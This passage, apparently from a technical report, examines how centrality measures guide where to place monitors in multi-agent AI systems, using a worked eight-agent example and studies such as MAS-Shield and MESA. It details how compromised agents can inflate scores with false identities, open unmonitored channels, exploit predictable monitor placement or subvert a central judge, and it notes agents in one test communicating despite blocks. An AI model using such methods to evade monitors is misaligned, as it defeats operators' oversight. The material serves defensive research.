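Ordinary shared storage, such as the code that Cursor's workers edit, can also link agents outside the logged channels. If an operator adds this storage to the graph as a node, the centrality scores depend on the length assigned to its links.

The table uses the earlier example of the folder that A and F share. It counts only paths between agents, so the folder can lie on a path but cannot start or end one.

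| | Folder left out | Direct link between A and F | Folder as a node, links of length 1 | Folder as a node, links of length ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 2.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| E | 12 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| F | 11 | 11.5 | 11 | 11.5 |
| A | 0 | 7.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Folder | – | – | 6 | 11 |

If the folder's links have length 1, the route from A to F through the folder has two steps, so some shortest paths still go through D and E. Halving the length of those links makes the route as short as a direct message, and the agents' scores match those for a direct link. The folder then scores 11, so the operator may want to inspect what goes into it. Links of length 1 are reasonable if F checks the folder only occasionally, because information then takes longer to arrive.

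If all eight agents use the folder, the choice between direct links and a folder node matters more. Direct links between all the agents would reduce every agent's betweenness to zero. If the folder is a node with links of length 1, its betweenness is 14.5, while D and F score 1.5 each and E scores 0.5. Eigenvector centrality also ranks the folder first, at 1.00, followed by D at 0.80 and A, B and C at 0.71. The agents keep their earlier order, but the gaps between them shrink.

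Replacing a shared resource with direct links can distort larger graphs too. Shvydun points out that linking everyone who attended the same event turns them into a clique, which lowers the betweenness of most members and can give disproportionately high scores to those who connect two cliques. *Effects of missing data in social networks* (Kossinets, 2006) found that leaving out some shared affiliations made networks look more clustered than they were. If a log covers only some of the company's folders, the teams may therefore look more separate than they are, and the agents between them more important.

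Permissions alone do not show how information moves through a shared resource such as a folder. An operator should draw a link to the folder from each agent that writes to it, and a link from the folder to each agent that reads it. If agent A only writes and agent F only reads, F cannot use the folder to influence A. A search tool that agents can only read from has outgoing links but no incoming ones, so its betweenness is zero, although false content in it could reach every agent that uses it. Either out-degree or Katz centrality based on outgoing links would reveal that reach. A tool is read-only in this sense only if nothing one agent does with it can change what another receives.

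### Testing a ranking against possible gaps

An operator can estimate how much a ranking depends on missing links without knowing which links are missing. *Influence of measurement errors on networks* addresses how to estimate a measure's robustness when the true network is unknown. A simple way is to add plausible links to the recorded graph one at a time and recalculate the scores for each. The company has 18 pairs of agents with no recorded link, and the table shows the betweenness scores after linking each pair.

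| Added link | Number of such links | D | E | F | Highest score among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C to E | 3 | 4 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| A, B or C to F | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| A, B or C to G or H | 6 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| D to F | 1 | 12 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| D to G or H | 2 | 12.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 |
| E to G or H | 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| G to H | 1 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 0 |

F stays in the top three in all 18 cases, and D is always in the top three or tied for third. E falls to fourth place in nine cases and to a score of zero in another. E ranks above F in the recorded graph, but F's importance is much less sensitive to a single missing link. An operator who has one monitor and doubts the log would do better to place it on F.

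The test treats all 18 links as equally likely, which they may not be. An operator who knows that A and F have access to the same folder should give a link between them more weight than one between agents with nothing in common. Several links may also be missing at once, and a larger system has too many combinations to test, so the operator would have to try a random sample.

The content of the logs can also reveal a missing channel. If F orders a payment to an account number that appears in none of the messages it received, F either made the number up or got it from somewhere the log does not cover. The operator could trace a sample of such details to their sources to learn which links to add before recalculating the scores.

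## When agents can change their own links

Gaps in a log are usually accidental, but a compromised agent may choose its links to change its score. The fourth premise, that the scores are robust to changes in the links, therefore also depends on how much the agents can influence the graph. If agents send work to high scorers, an agent with an inflated score receives work it should not have. If the operator monitors high scorers, agents with inflated scores use up the monitoring budget.

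### Who creates the links

If the operator creates and enforces every link, an agent cannot change any score computed from the links alone. But it still controls how many messages it sends, so it can affect scores that weight links by message count. If the eight-agent company had two relays side by side and the operator treated busy channels as short, one relay could send extra messages and get all the betweenness credit for the pairs of agents that the relays connect.

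If agents choose their partners within limits, such as a list of permitted contacts, each agent also controls its outgoing links. It can raise its out-degree, HITS hub score and outgoing Katz centrality by writing to more agents. The higher scores are partly accurate, because an agent that writes to more agents can spread a fault further, but they are misleading if the recipients don't read the messages. An agent has less control over its in-degree because other agents have to write to it, although it can prompt them to reply.

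If anyone can join, as on Moltbook, an attacker also controls how many false identities, or sybils, it creates and all the links among them. Closed systems can have the same problem if a compromised agent has permission to create subagents, since each one adds a node to the graph.

### Why most scores cannot resist false identities

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that the only symmetric scoring rules that fully resist false identities are those that never rank one agent above another. Traupman explains that a rule is symmetric if relabelling the nodes leaves the scores unchanged. Degree, betweenness, eigenvector centrality, Katz centrality and ordinary PageRank are all symmetric, because they use only the pattern of links. The theorem assumes that the attacker can create as many identities as it needs and link them as it likes.

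The proof works by copying the network. Suppose H, the company's e-mail agent, ranks below D. H registers eight false agents and links them to one another in the same way as the real eight. The graph now consists of two identical halves, and swapping each agent's name with its copy's would leave the graph unchanged. A symmetric rule must therefore give the false D the same score as the real one, so one of H's identities now ties with D.

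The same argument works for any network in which one agent outranks another. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric rule can resist attackers even if they add only one extra identity. Loiseau also gives a related result for networks with fixed membership. If a rule is symmetric and an extra incoming link never lowers an agent's rank, some agent in some network can improve its rank by misreporting how much it trusts others.

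Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank*, use the copying argument to measure how much an attacker can gain. They assume that new nodes are free, that taking over existing ones is not, and that a few trusted nodes cannot be taken over. Under a scoring rule that ignores which nodes are trusted, an attacker can obtain half of the total score for free by copying the whole network. They also point out that a node can inflate its HITS hub score for free, because the score depends on the node's own outgoing links, and they cite a report that HITS was unusable for web search by 2007.

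### How one false identity raises a PageRank score

Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) report in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* that a node can often multiply its PageRank by three or four using one false identity, without copying the whole network. A node's PageRank is 1 divided by the average number of steps a random reader takes to return to it. The node can shorten this time by linking only to a partner, such as the false identity, that links only back. The reader then returns in two steps unless a random jump comes first. With the usual jump probability of 0.15, the chance of returning this way is 0.85², or 0.72, so each arrival from elsewhere leads to an average of 3.6 visits.

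Suppose each agent in the company reports which others it relies on, and each report creates a link to the agent it names. At first, every agent relies equally on all its neighbours. G then registers one false identity. G reports that it relies only on the false identity, and the false identity reports that it relies only on G. None of the other agents relies on G more than before, but G moves from joint last to first on PageRank.

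Hopcroft and Sheldon propose a different score, the probability that the reader reaches an agent before the first random jump. An agent's own links cannot affect this probability, because the reader follows them only after reaching the agent. The table compares the two scores for G when the reader can start, and land after each jump, at any identity, and when it can do so only at the eight agents the operator knows.

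| Score | Where the reader starts | G before | G after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | Any identity | 0.072 (joint last) | 0.191 (first) |
| PageRank | The eight known agents | 0.072 (joint last) | 0.157 (first) |
| Chance of being reached | Any identity | 0.291 (joint last) | 0.353 (second) |
| Chance of being reached | The eight known agents | 0.291 (joint last) | 0.291 (ahead of H only) |

In this example, the operator needs both changes. Restricting the starting points leaves G first on PageRank because the loop still raises its score. Changing the score removes the benefit of the loop, but G still gains when the reader starts at the false identity. With both changes, G's score stays the same, and G passes H only because H loses some readers who used to reach it through G.

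Hopcroft and Sheldon prove limits on this remaining influence. An agent that changes only its own links cannot overtake another whose score is at least twice as high. With a jump probability of *p*, it can match or overtake at most 1/(*pγ*) agents whose scores are at least 1 + *γ* times its own. If *p* is 0.15 and *γ* is 0.5, that is 13 agents. This limit is useful in a system of thousands but guarantees almost nothing in a system of eight. If the reader may start at any false identity, an attacker who creates enough of them can also raise its chance of being reached to almost 0.85 and reduce everyone else's to almost zero.

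### Starting from trusted agents

A score that starts from trusted agents is not symmetric, because swapping the names of a trusted and an untrusted agent changes the result, so Cheng and Friedman's theorem does not apply to it. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* reports that they also showed that some asymmetric rules resist false identities.

Loiseau compares two such rules. The first scores an agent by the maximum flow of trust that can reach it from a trusted starting agent. An attacker cannot increase its own score with false identities, because any trust reaching them must first pass through the attacker's incoming links. It can still improve its rank, for instance by refusing to pass trust on to a rival. The second rule, PathRank, uses the shortest path from the starting agent, with stronger trust counting as a shorter link. It protects both scores and ranks. An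 attacker cannot be on the shortest path to an agent closer to the start, so it cannot lower that agent's rank.

These rules have drawbacks. If PageRank always restarts at one trusted agent, that agent receives at least 15% of the total score, whatever its real importance. Farach-Colton and colleagues reduce this distortion by calculating PageRank separately from several trusted agents, taking each agent's lowest score and rescaling the results, but with *k* trusted agents this may reduce resistance to false identities by a factor of up to about 3*k*. *MeritRank* (2022) also allows attackers some gain from false identities but aims to limit it. The protection also depends on the trusted agents staying honest.

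An operator must also decide which way the links should point. Hopcroft and Sheldon's guarantee covers changes to an agent's outgoing links, but it no longer applies if the operator reverses the links to find out how far a fault would spread, because the score then depends on the sender's own choices. The operator can avoid this by letting receivers create the links, as in the example with G, so that an agent scores highly if others rely on it.

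### Measuring how easily a rank changes

These theorems show whether an agent can manipulate a score, but not how many links it would have to change. Wąs, Waniek and colleagues (2020), in *The Manipulability of Centrality Measures*, looked for a single number between 0 and 1 to express this. They set out seven axioms, which are requirements for that number and not for the centrality measures themselves:

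1. The number is 0 if no permitted set of changes can shift the agent's rank in the intended direction.
2. It is 1 if every permitted set of changes does so.
3. If every set of changes that works against one centrality measure also works against another, the second measure cannot be rated as harder to manipulate.
4. Only the sets of changes that work matter, so the names of the agents, networks and measures make no difference.
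5. Forbidding a change that the agent never needs leaves the number the same.
6. For a mixture of two kinds of network, the number is the weighted average of the numbers for each.
7. If exactly *k* changes are needed, the number can be 1/*k*, for every possible *k*.

Wąs and colleagues proved that the first six axioms allow only numbers that depend on *k*, the fewest changes needed in each network. Adding the seventh leaves only the average of 1/*k* across the networks, with impossible cases counted as 0.

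For example, suppose F wants to overtake D in the original company and can add its own links. F needs two new links to overtake D by degree, such as one to A and one to B, so the number is 1/2. A link to A is enough to overtake D by betweenness, so the number is 1.

The proofs cover raising and lowering a rank, but the experiments tested only lowering. They used six kinds of computer-generated networks with 8 to 50 members, and the agent trying to lower its rank was the one with the highest average ranking. A single change was usually enough. The number was mostly between 0.8 and 1, except in networks grown by preferential attachment, where it was lower and fell as the network grew. Degree was usually the hardest measure to manipulate, probably because an agent has to close a gap in degree one link at a time, while one well-chosen link can greatly change the other scores.

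In these results, a fall from first place to second counts as much as a fall to last place, but an operator who watches the top three agents would still be watching the one in second. The results also treat all changes to links as equally difficult, although some may need another agent's cooperation. Still, they suggest that ranking agents by degree is a useful check on ranking them by betweenness.

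*Network Members Can Hide from Group Centrality Measures* (Waniek and Rahwan, 2023) proves that finding the best changes for lowering a group's betweenness is computationally hard. But worst-case hardness gives little protection if agents can easily find changes that are good enough.

### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to let only the operator create links and to block all others. This removes most of an agent's control over its score, but it makes the system less flexible because agents can no longer find their own partners. It also depends on the blocks working, and in OpenAI's July 2026 test they did not stop the agents from communicating.

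Verifying identities makes false ones harder to create. Traupman describes systems that require new users to perform a computation or pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out. A CAPTCHA makes little sense if the legitimate members are programs, so the operator would have to issue credentials instead. But an agent that comes under an attacker's control still has valid credentials, and so do any subagents it is allowed to create. The operator can limit the problem of subagents by treating each agent and all the subagents it creates as one node. Subagents then cannot gain centrality from links among themselves, but the operator can no longer see which of them matters most.

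Another option is to weight each link by how much of the sender's information the receiver used. If D's report contains a price that A supplied, the link from D to A gains weight, but a hundred messages that D ignored add nothing. This stops an agent from inflating its score just by sending more messages. However, the operator has to trace facts from one message to the next and may miss ideas that an agent has reworded. False identities can also raise their scores by using one another's messages, so this safeguard works best with trusted starting points.

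Comparing scores over time can reveal an agent whose importance has suddenly risen. But innocent changes to links can shift scores just as much, especially betweenness. For example, a new direct channel between D and F reduced E's betweenness to zero. On an open forum like Moltbook, where the top-ranked agents change constantly, an alarm based on rank would go off often. A comparison is more informative if the operator also records who opened each new link and for which task.

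The operator can also compute the scores over all channels together, including messages, shared files and tools. A link through a shared folder, like the one between A and F, then counts, and an agent cannot change its score merely by moving its traffic from one recorded channel to another. To combine the channels, the operator must decide how many messages a file counts as, and this choice may affect the ranking.

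The evidence for trusted starting points is mainly proofs about web pages and reputation systems, and Wąs and colleagues tested computer-generated networks, not AI agents. The experiments by Yu and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues did use language-model agents, but the researchers chose the layouts in advance. The results therefore don't show whether a centrality ranking still identifies the dangerous agents when those agents can change their links. Researchers could test this by running the same tasks first with fixed links and then with a compromised agent that can open new ones. In both conditions, they would compare how much harm monitors prevent when placed on the highest-scoring agents and when placed at random.

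## Placing a limited number of monitors

An operator with only two monitors can choose poorly by following the fifth premise of the argument for watching central agents and placing them on the two highest scorers. This can happen even if the scores are accurate and no agent can manipulate them, because a centrality score describes one agent at a time. Two agents may both score highly because they handle the same messages, and the second monitor then mostly duplicates the first.

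### Choosing a set of agents

In the eight-agent company, D and E tie for the highest betweenness with 12 each, and F is third with 11. Monitoring two agents leaves six unmonitored, which form 15 pairs. If the operator monitors D and E, a monitored agent lies on the shortest path for 9 of the 15 pairs. If the operator monitors D and F, this rises to 12. D lies between most of the pairs that E lies between, while F also lies between E and G, E and H, and G and H.

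The table compares several choices on the recorded graph and on the graph in which A and F also share a folder.

| Monitored agents | Pairs covered, recorded graph | Pairs covered, with the A–F link |
|---|---|---|
| D and F | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| D and E | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| E and F | 9 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| A and D | 8 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

By this count, the unlogged folder makes the top two scorers useless, because every shortest path that used to run through D and E now goes directly from A to F. D and F cover as many pairs as before.

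Everett and Borgatti (1999), in *The centrality of groups and classes*, extended centrality from individuals to groups. The betweenness of a group *S* is

*C<sub>B</sub>*(*S*) = Σ *σ<sub>st</sub>*(*S*) / *σ<sub>st</sub>*

This is Freeman's formula with a group in place of a single agent. *σ<sub>st</sub>*(*S*) counts the shortest paths that pass through at least one member of the group, and the sum runs over all pairs of agents outside the group. A path that passes through both D and F counts once, so overlap does not raise the score. Dividing the sum by the number of outside pairs gives 0.60 for {D, E} and 0.80 for {D, F}.

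Placing three monitors on the highest scorers, D, E and F, covers 7 of the 10 pairs among the other five agents. Placing them on A, D and F covers 9 of 10, although A has a betweenness of zero. E adds nothing to D and F because they are its only neighbours, so everything E sends or receives already passes through one of them. Everett and Borgatti also proposed a measure of efficiency, which shows how much of a group's centrality comes from only a few of its members.

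Software does not always follow the definition. According to the documentation for cograph's *group_centrality*, the corresponding function in NetworkX, a widely used Python package, gives different values on some networks. NetworkX's *group_betweenness_centrality* also counts each pair twice in a directed graph, once in each direction. An operator can check a program by running it on a small network with a known answer, such as the 12 pairs for D and F.

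### The key-player problem

In *The Key Player Problem*, Borgatti distinguishes two goals that a single ranking cannot serve. One is to find the *k* members whose removal would most disrupt communication among the rest, as when a health agency decides whom to immunise. The other is to find the *k* members best connected to everyone else, as when the agency chooses people to spread advice. Borgatti returned to the subject in *Identifying sets of key players in a social network* (2006).

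For the disruption problem, Borgatti measures fragmentation, the share of the remaining pairs that can no longer reach each other:

*F* = 1 − Σ *s<sub>k</sub>*(*s<sub>k</sub>* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

The sum covers the separate pieces of the network, *s<sub>k</sub>* is the number of members in piece *k*, and *n* is the number of members left. Removing D and E from the company leaves two pieces of three agents, so *F* is 1 − 12/30, or 0.60. Removing D and F leaves the three research agents together and E, G and H each isolated, so *F* is 1 − 6/30, or 0.80.

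These figures match group betweenness only because the company has no alternative routes. If it had a second relay beside E, E would still have a betweenness of 6, but removing E would not disconnect any agents. Borgatti gives an example in which removing the most central member leaves the network connected, while removing a member with lower betweenness splits it into five parts.

Reaching every agent matters to an operator who wants to hear of trouble early. Together, D and F are directly linked to all six other agents. If agents copy a false claim to all their neighbours, it reaches D or F within one round wherever it starts. With monitors on D and E instead, a claim that starts at G or H takes two rounds to reach a monitor.

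The best set of agents to monitor can depend on whether the goal is to break up the network or to reach all of it quickly. In a network of 63 suspected terrorists, Borgatti's program found three people whose removal would split the network into seven pieces, and three who could reach everyone within two links. Only two people were in both sets. An operator who plans to isolate compromised agents should therefore choose the set by fragmentation, while one who only wants to detect false claims quickly should choose it by reach.

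The company has only 28 possible pairs of agents, so the operator can try them all. Trying every set is impractical when choosing 10 agents from 100, because there are about 17 trillion sets. Borgatti's program instead starts with a random set and repeatedly makes the swap that improves the result most, until no swap helps. Because this search can get stuck on a mediocre set, the program repeats it from dozens of random starting sets.

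### Adding one monitor at a time

A simpler method, greedy selection, repeatedly adds the monitor that covers the most pairs of agents that existing monitors miss. The table shows the results for all 28 pairs in the company. A pair counts as covered if a monitored agent is anywhere on the shortest path between them, including the ends, because a monitor on D also reads D's own messages.

| Agent | Pairs covered alone | Pairs added after D | Pairs added after D and F |
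|---|---|---|---|
| D | 19 | – | – |
| E | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| F | 18 | 6 | – |
| A, B, C (each) | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| G, H (each) | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The program would pick D, then F, then one of the research agents, for a total of 27 pairs. An agent's contribution never grows as the set gets larger. This property, called submodularity, gives greedy selection a performance guarantee.

Suppose the best set of *k* monitors covers 25 pairs and the program has covered fewer. Adding the whole best set would close the gap between the two totals. A monitor's contribution never grows as others are added, so the individual contributions of the set's *k* members add up to at least the gap, and at least one member would close 1/*k* of it or more. The program always adds the monitor with the largest contribution, so each step closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap. After *k* steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup>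 of the best total. This fraction is always below 1/*e*, or about 37%, so greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best result.

The program can choose a placement that is worse than the best one and still meet the guarantee. D and E tie as the best place for the first monitor, and if the program starts with E, no second monitor adds more than 3 pairs. The two monitors then cover 22 pairs, while D and F would cover 25. This is 88% of the best possible coverage, above the 75% guaranteed for two monitors.

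Monitors may also differ in cost, since some agents send far more text than others. Stanford SNAP's *Outbreak Detection in Networks*, a set of course notes, shows that picking the best value for money can fail badly. Suppose the budget is 100 units. One monitor costs 1 unit and catches 2 attacks, and another costs 100 units and catches 100. The first is better value, but buying it leaves too little for the second. Ignoring cost can fail just as badly, because the operator might spend the whole budget on one monitor that catches 101 attacks when the same budget could have bought a hundred monitors that catch 100 each.

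Leskovec and colleagues (2007) proposed a remedy called CELF, which runs greedy selection once with each rule and keeps the better result. This guarantees at least half of 63%, or about 32%, of the best possible result. CELF also saves time because an agent's contribution can only shrink as monitors are added. If its old contribution is already too small for the agent to be chosen next, the program does not need to recalculate it.

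The guarantee fails when monitors are useful only in combination. To learn whether E alters requests, the operator must compare what E receives with what it sends. A monitor on either channel alone reveals nothing about this, so greedy selection may never choose either one. The guarantee also applies only to the quantity that the program counts. If the operator cares only about payments, a single monitor on F captures every instruction that reaches G, and covering more pairs does not help.

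### Auditing the most central 30%

In MAS-Shield, Wang and colleagues rank agents by the sum of their degree, betweenness and closeness, after scaling for network size, and audit the top 30%. In the company, D scores 1.73, F scores 1.45 and E scores 1.44. Two audits would therefore go to D and F, the best pair, although F leads E by only 0.01. A third would go to E.

The audit has two stages. First, three small models drawn at random from a pool each judge whether an output is safe. If any of them judges it unsafe, a group of larger models votes on it. If the output passes, the system accepts the chain of agents that led to it without checking them; otherwise, it traces the error back through the chain. The audit can therefore find a bad agent that is not on the list if its error reaches an agent that is.

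Wang and colleagues tested systems of six working agents, one of them malicious, with six auditors. Across five layouts and four sets of questions, attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 21.4 percentage points, and the defence restored 19.8 of them, which gives their reported recovery rate of 92.5%.

They also compared centrality with random selection on common-sense questions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

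| Layout | Attack, no defence | Random agents audited | Central agents audited | All agents audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 67.9 | 87.7 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| Ring | 65.4 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.4 |
| Complete network | 68.8 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| Star | 68.7 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Tree | 65.3 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 90.2 |

Choosing agents by centrality helps most in the star, adding about 5 points, compared with about 3 in the chain and tree. It makes almost no difference in the ring and the complete network, as expected when all positions are equivalent. Averaged over the five layouts, auditing random agents recovered 86% of the lost accuracy, auditing central agents 95%, and auditing everyone 97%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from auditing any agents at all, perhaps because tracing errors back makes up for a poor choice of starting point.

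These results support using some measure of position in uneven layouts, but they cannot show which one, because Wang and colleagues did not test degree, betweenness and closeness separately. The top 30% of six agents is only one or two agents, so the experiment also provides little evidence about overlap in larger sets.

The savings in time are clearer. With no attack, the defence added 13.9% to the running time, while having agents vote on everything added 48.0%. The small models alone raised false alarms on 11% to 13% of harmless outputs, and the second-stage vote reduced this to between 2% and 3%.

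### Ranking channels instead of agents

In *MESA*, Li and colleagues tested more directly whether graph measures can guide monitoring. They ranked individual channels and measured the damage from corrupting each one in turn. They used six designed layouts (hub, chain, hierarchy, ring, mesh and a hybrid) and two kinds of random network, with five to seven agents working on customer service, programming and debate tasks.

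In the customer-service task, each agent sees only the information its role requires. For example, one reads the order database and another has the refund policy. The worst 20% of channels in this task accounted for 59% of successful attacks, so identifying those channels in advance would help an operator a lot.

Li and colleagues' score uses six features of the graph:

- link betweenness, which counts the shortest paths along a channel
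- whether any alternative route exists
- how short the best alternative is
- the number of links at the better-connected end
- the sender's out-degree
- the receiver's in-degree

It also uses two tests on ordinary tasks with no attack. One removes the channel and measures how much accuracy falls. The other keeps the channel but replaces its messages with filler that contains no information. The researchers convert each feature to a rank between 0 and 1 and average the ranks. Weights fitted to data from past attacks did no better than equal weights.

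The three degree features give a channel a lower risk score when the agents at its ends have more links. In MAS-Shield, a high degree instead makes an agent more likely to be audited. Extra links increase the reach of a compromised agent, but Li and colleagues corrupted only one channel at a time. In that case, a well-connected receiver can check the bad message against the other messages it receives, and a well-connected sender may have told other agents the truth.

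In the company, this choice changes which links rank highest. D–E has the highest link betweenness, with 16 pairs, and F–G has only 7. When we average all six graph features, E–F and F–G both score about 0.79, and D–E falls to 0.65 because D has so many links. The payment channel, F–G, rises towards the top, but so does the e-mail channel, F–H, because it has the same features.

Counting links is only a rough guide to redundancy. A supervisor may hear from four agents, but if only one of them can report the purchase date, the other three links do not help the supervisor check it. The test with filler messages detects this dependence, because accuracy falls if no other agent can supply the missing fact.

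The table shows the share of successful customer-service attacks that began on a selected channel.

| How channels were chosen | 10% of channels | 20% of channels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| Graph features only | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| Graph features and tests on ordinary tasks | 33.9% | 42.9% |

The graph features alone were barely better than chance, and adding the tests on ordinary tasks doubled the result. A ranking based on the actual attack results would have covered 39.6% at the 10% budget, so the full score came fairly close to the best possible. Random choice covers more than 10% because the researchers rounded up to whole channels, so a chain with four channels gets one monitor, or 25%.

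This is evidence against choosing channels from the graph alone, but not against betweenness specifically. Li and colleagues averaged link betweenness with five other features, three of them based on degree, and did not report how link betweenness performed by itself.

Their measure of coverage does not test the problem of overlap either, because an attack counts as covered only if a monitor sits on the channel where it began. Monitors further along that would have caught the attack are ignored, so the best set of channels to monitor is always the most damaging ones. In the company, a false account number from A would count as missed unless the operator monitored A's own channel, even if a monitor on F–G could stop the payment.

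The full score also worked less well when agents shared information. In the programming task, where every agent saw the specification, it beat random choice by only 1.2 percentage points at either budget. On the random networks, the average rank correlation between score and damage was 0.13 for the graph features and 0.19 for the full score. The customer-service result did carry over when the researchers rebuilt that system in different software, LangGraph. There, the scores correlated with the measured damage at 0.71 and 0.86 for the two models tested.

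Li and colleagues also tried adding the distance from a channel to the agent that makes the final decision, but coverage fell by 4.4 percentage points. A channel's closeness to that agent may matter less than whether it carries a fact that no other agent can check.

### Adding a working detector

A monitor on the channel where an attack begins must detect the attack to stop it. Li and colleagues therefore placed a detector on the chosen channels. It checks whether the claims in a message agree with what the receiver has learned from other sources, and replaces suspicious messages with a neutral placeholder. They tested it on customer service with two models and five layouts.

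| Channels monitored | Attacks prevented | 95% confidence interval | Accuracy with no attack | Detector calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 14.0% | 0.1% to 29.4% | 97.4% | 2,925 |
| Top 20% by full score | 32.2% | 21.0% to 44.2% | 93.3% | 3,105 |
| Random 40% | 21.6% | 7.4% to 38.4% | 94.7% | 5,944 |
| Top 40% by full score | 33.1% | 17.7% to 47.7% | 92.0% | 6,008 |
| All | 34.0% | 15.6% to 53.5% | 90.9% | 13,990 |

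Monitoring a well-chosen fifth of the channels prevented nearly as many attacks as monitoring every channel, with less than a quarter of the detector calls. The estimates are uncertain, because they come from only ten combinations of model and layout, and the intervals for the top 20% and the random 20% overlap. The detector also matters, because about two thirds of the attacks succeeded even with every channel monitored, and better placement cannot fix that.

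When there was no attack, the detector lowered accuracy by four points more on important channels than on random ones, even though it wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless messages on the important channels and 15% on the random ones. A false alarm does more harm where the receiver needs the message. The operator therefore needs the most accurate monitors on the most important channels, and may prefer to have a person review an alarm there before blocking anything.

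Li and colleagues did not run the detector on channels chosen by graph features alone. The prevention figures therefore support their full score, including its tests on ordinary tasks, but do not show how well centrality would have done.

An operator can also limit the ranking to channels that an attacker can realistically reach. In the ring, corrupting a channel from an internal agent succeeded about 70% of the time, but the attacker must control that agent or its connection. Across the layouts, attacks succeeded 5% to 18% of the time through channels that carry customers' words or records that users can edit. Agents trusted the database's reports more than customers' own statements, so the database channel was the more dangerous of the two. When the researchers protected the highest-ranked reachable channels, attack success fell from 16.3% to 10.4% in the hub but did not change in the hybrid,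 ring or mesh.

### Why randomise the placement

If the operator places monitors by a fixed rule, an attacker can work out which channels are unwatched. Unpredictable placement can help, as a small game shows. Suppose the operator can watch either the payment channel F–G or the e-mail channel F–H. An attack does 3 units of harm on the payment channel and 2 on the e-mail channel, and a monitor stops any attack on the channel it watches. The attacker knows how often the operator watches each channel, but not which one the operator is watching today.

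| How the operator places the monitor | Expected harm from attacking payments | Expected harm from attacking e-mail | Harm if the attacker chooses well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on payments | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Always on e-mail | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Half the time on each | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 60% payments, 40% e-mail | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The best plan makes both attacks equally attractive. If *p* is the probability of watching payments, the expected harms are 3(1 − *p*) and 2*p*, which are equal when *p* is 0.6.

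Randomising among only the highest-ranked channels is better than randomising among all of them. Suppose an attack on a third channel could do only 1 unit of harm. If the operator watches each of the three a third of the time, an attack on payments does an expected 2 units of harm, which is no better than always watching payments. Under the 60–40 plan, the attacker still gains more from attacking either of the two important channels than from attacking the third, so the operator can leave the third unwatched.

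Randomising helps when the monitor is reliable enough to make attackers switch channels. If it catches only one attack in three, always watching payments leaves an expected harm of 2 on each channel, so watching e-mail some of the time would only make attacks on payments more rewarding.

Li and colleagues tested this idea with two protected channels and three corrupted ones, in a chain, a ring and a hub. The table shows the success rates of an attacker that knew only the ranking of channels and one that also knew how the operator chose which to protect. Under fixed placement, an attacker that knows the rule also knows which channels are protected.

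| Placement | Attacker knew the ranking | Attacker also knew the placement rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, top two | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Random among the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |
| Random among all channels | 14.7% | 55.0% |

Choosing at random among the top four slightly reduced protection against the less informed attacker but increased it by more against the better informed one. Choosing among the top three hardly helped, probably because the choice was still too predictable, and the better informed attacker still succeeded 58.1% of the time. Even in the best result, nearly half of the attacks succeeded, so randomising is a useful addition to good placement but a weak defence by itself. It also works only if the operator draws a new set of monitors before each run and keeps it secret.

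These attackers could not change the graph. An agent that can open its own channels, as in OpenAI's July 2026 test, may avoid the monitors. If A opened a direct channel to G in the company, monitors on D and F would cover 9 of 15 pairs instead of 12. The three lost pairs link A, B and C to G, the agent that makes payments. An operator whose agents can change their links therefore has to monitor the creation of channels as well as the messages on them.

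### When the monitor becomes the critical point

Adding a monitor changes the network. If one monitoring program had to approve every message in the company, it would stand between all 28 pairs of agents, while D stands between 12. An attacker who controlled it could let false messages through or block true ones anywhere in the system. The monitor would also read text from every agent, including text an attacker may have written to mislead it.

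Wang and colleagues tested a single judge that colluded with a malicious agent. Accuracy on common-sense questions fell to between 49% and 60%, depending on the layout, compared with 65% to 69% when the system was under attack and had no defence. When they instead compromised a randomly chosen auditor, which was the judge about one time in six, accuracy with a single judge was between 83% and 86%. A single judge therefore improved accuracy when it was usually honest, but reduced it below the level with no defence when the attacker could target the judge.

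An honest monitor in a central place can do harm by mistake. *BlindGuard* (2025), which describes a detector that isolates suspicious agents, reports a false alarm about the harmless agent at the centre of a star. The defence cut that agent's outgoing channels, so it could not redistribute anything. At the edge of the star, the same mistake would have silenced only one agent. In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead train a neural network to look for anomalies in the whole graph of messages. This avoids choosing a few positions in advance, but a false alarm about a hub would be just as disruptive if the response were to cut its links.

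MAS-Shield reduces its dependence on any one monitor by drawing three small auditor models at random and requiring all of them to approve an output. If 9 of 30 auditors were compromised, the chance of drawing three compromised ones would be about 2%. One compromised auditor can still force a vote each time by objecting to everything, which uses extra computation but does not decide the outcome. The calculation assumes that uncompromised auditors catch the error. If all the auditors run on the same model, one misleading message may fool all of them, and adding more would help little.

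An operator can also limit what a monitor can do. A monitor that can only approve or flag messages, not rewrite them, cannot insert a false account number. The operator must also decide what happens when the monitor stops working. If messages wait for its approval, the failure of a central monitor stops the whole company, but if they pass unchecked, an attacker has a reason to make it fail. F's payment instructions could wait for a person to approve them while the research agents carry on without the monitor.
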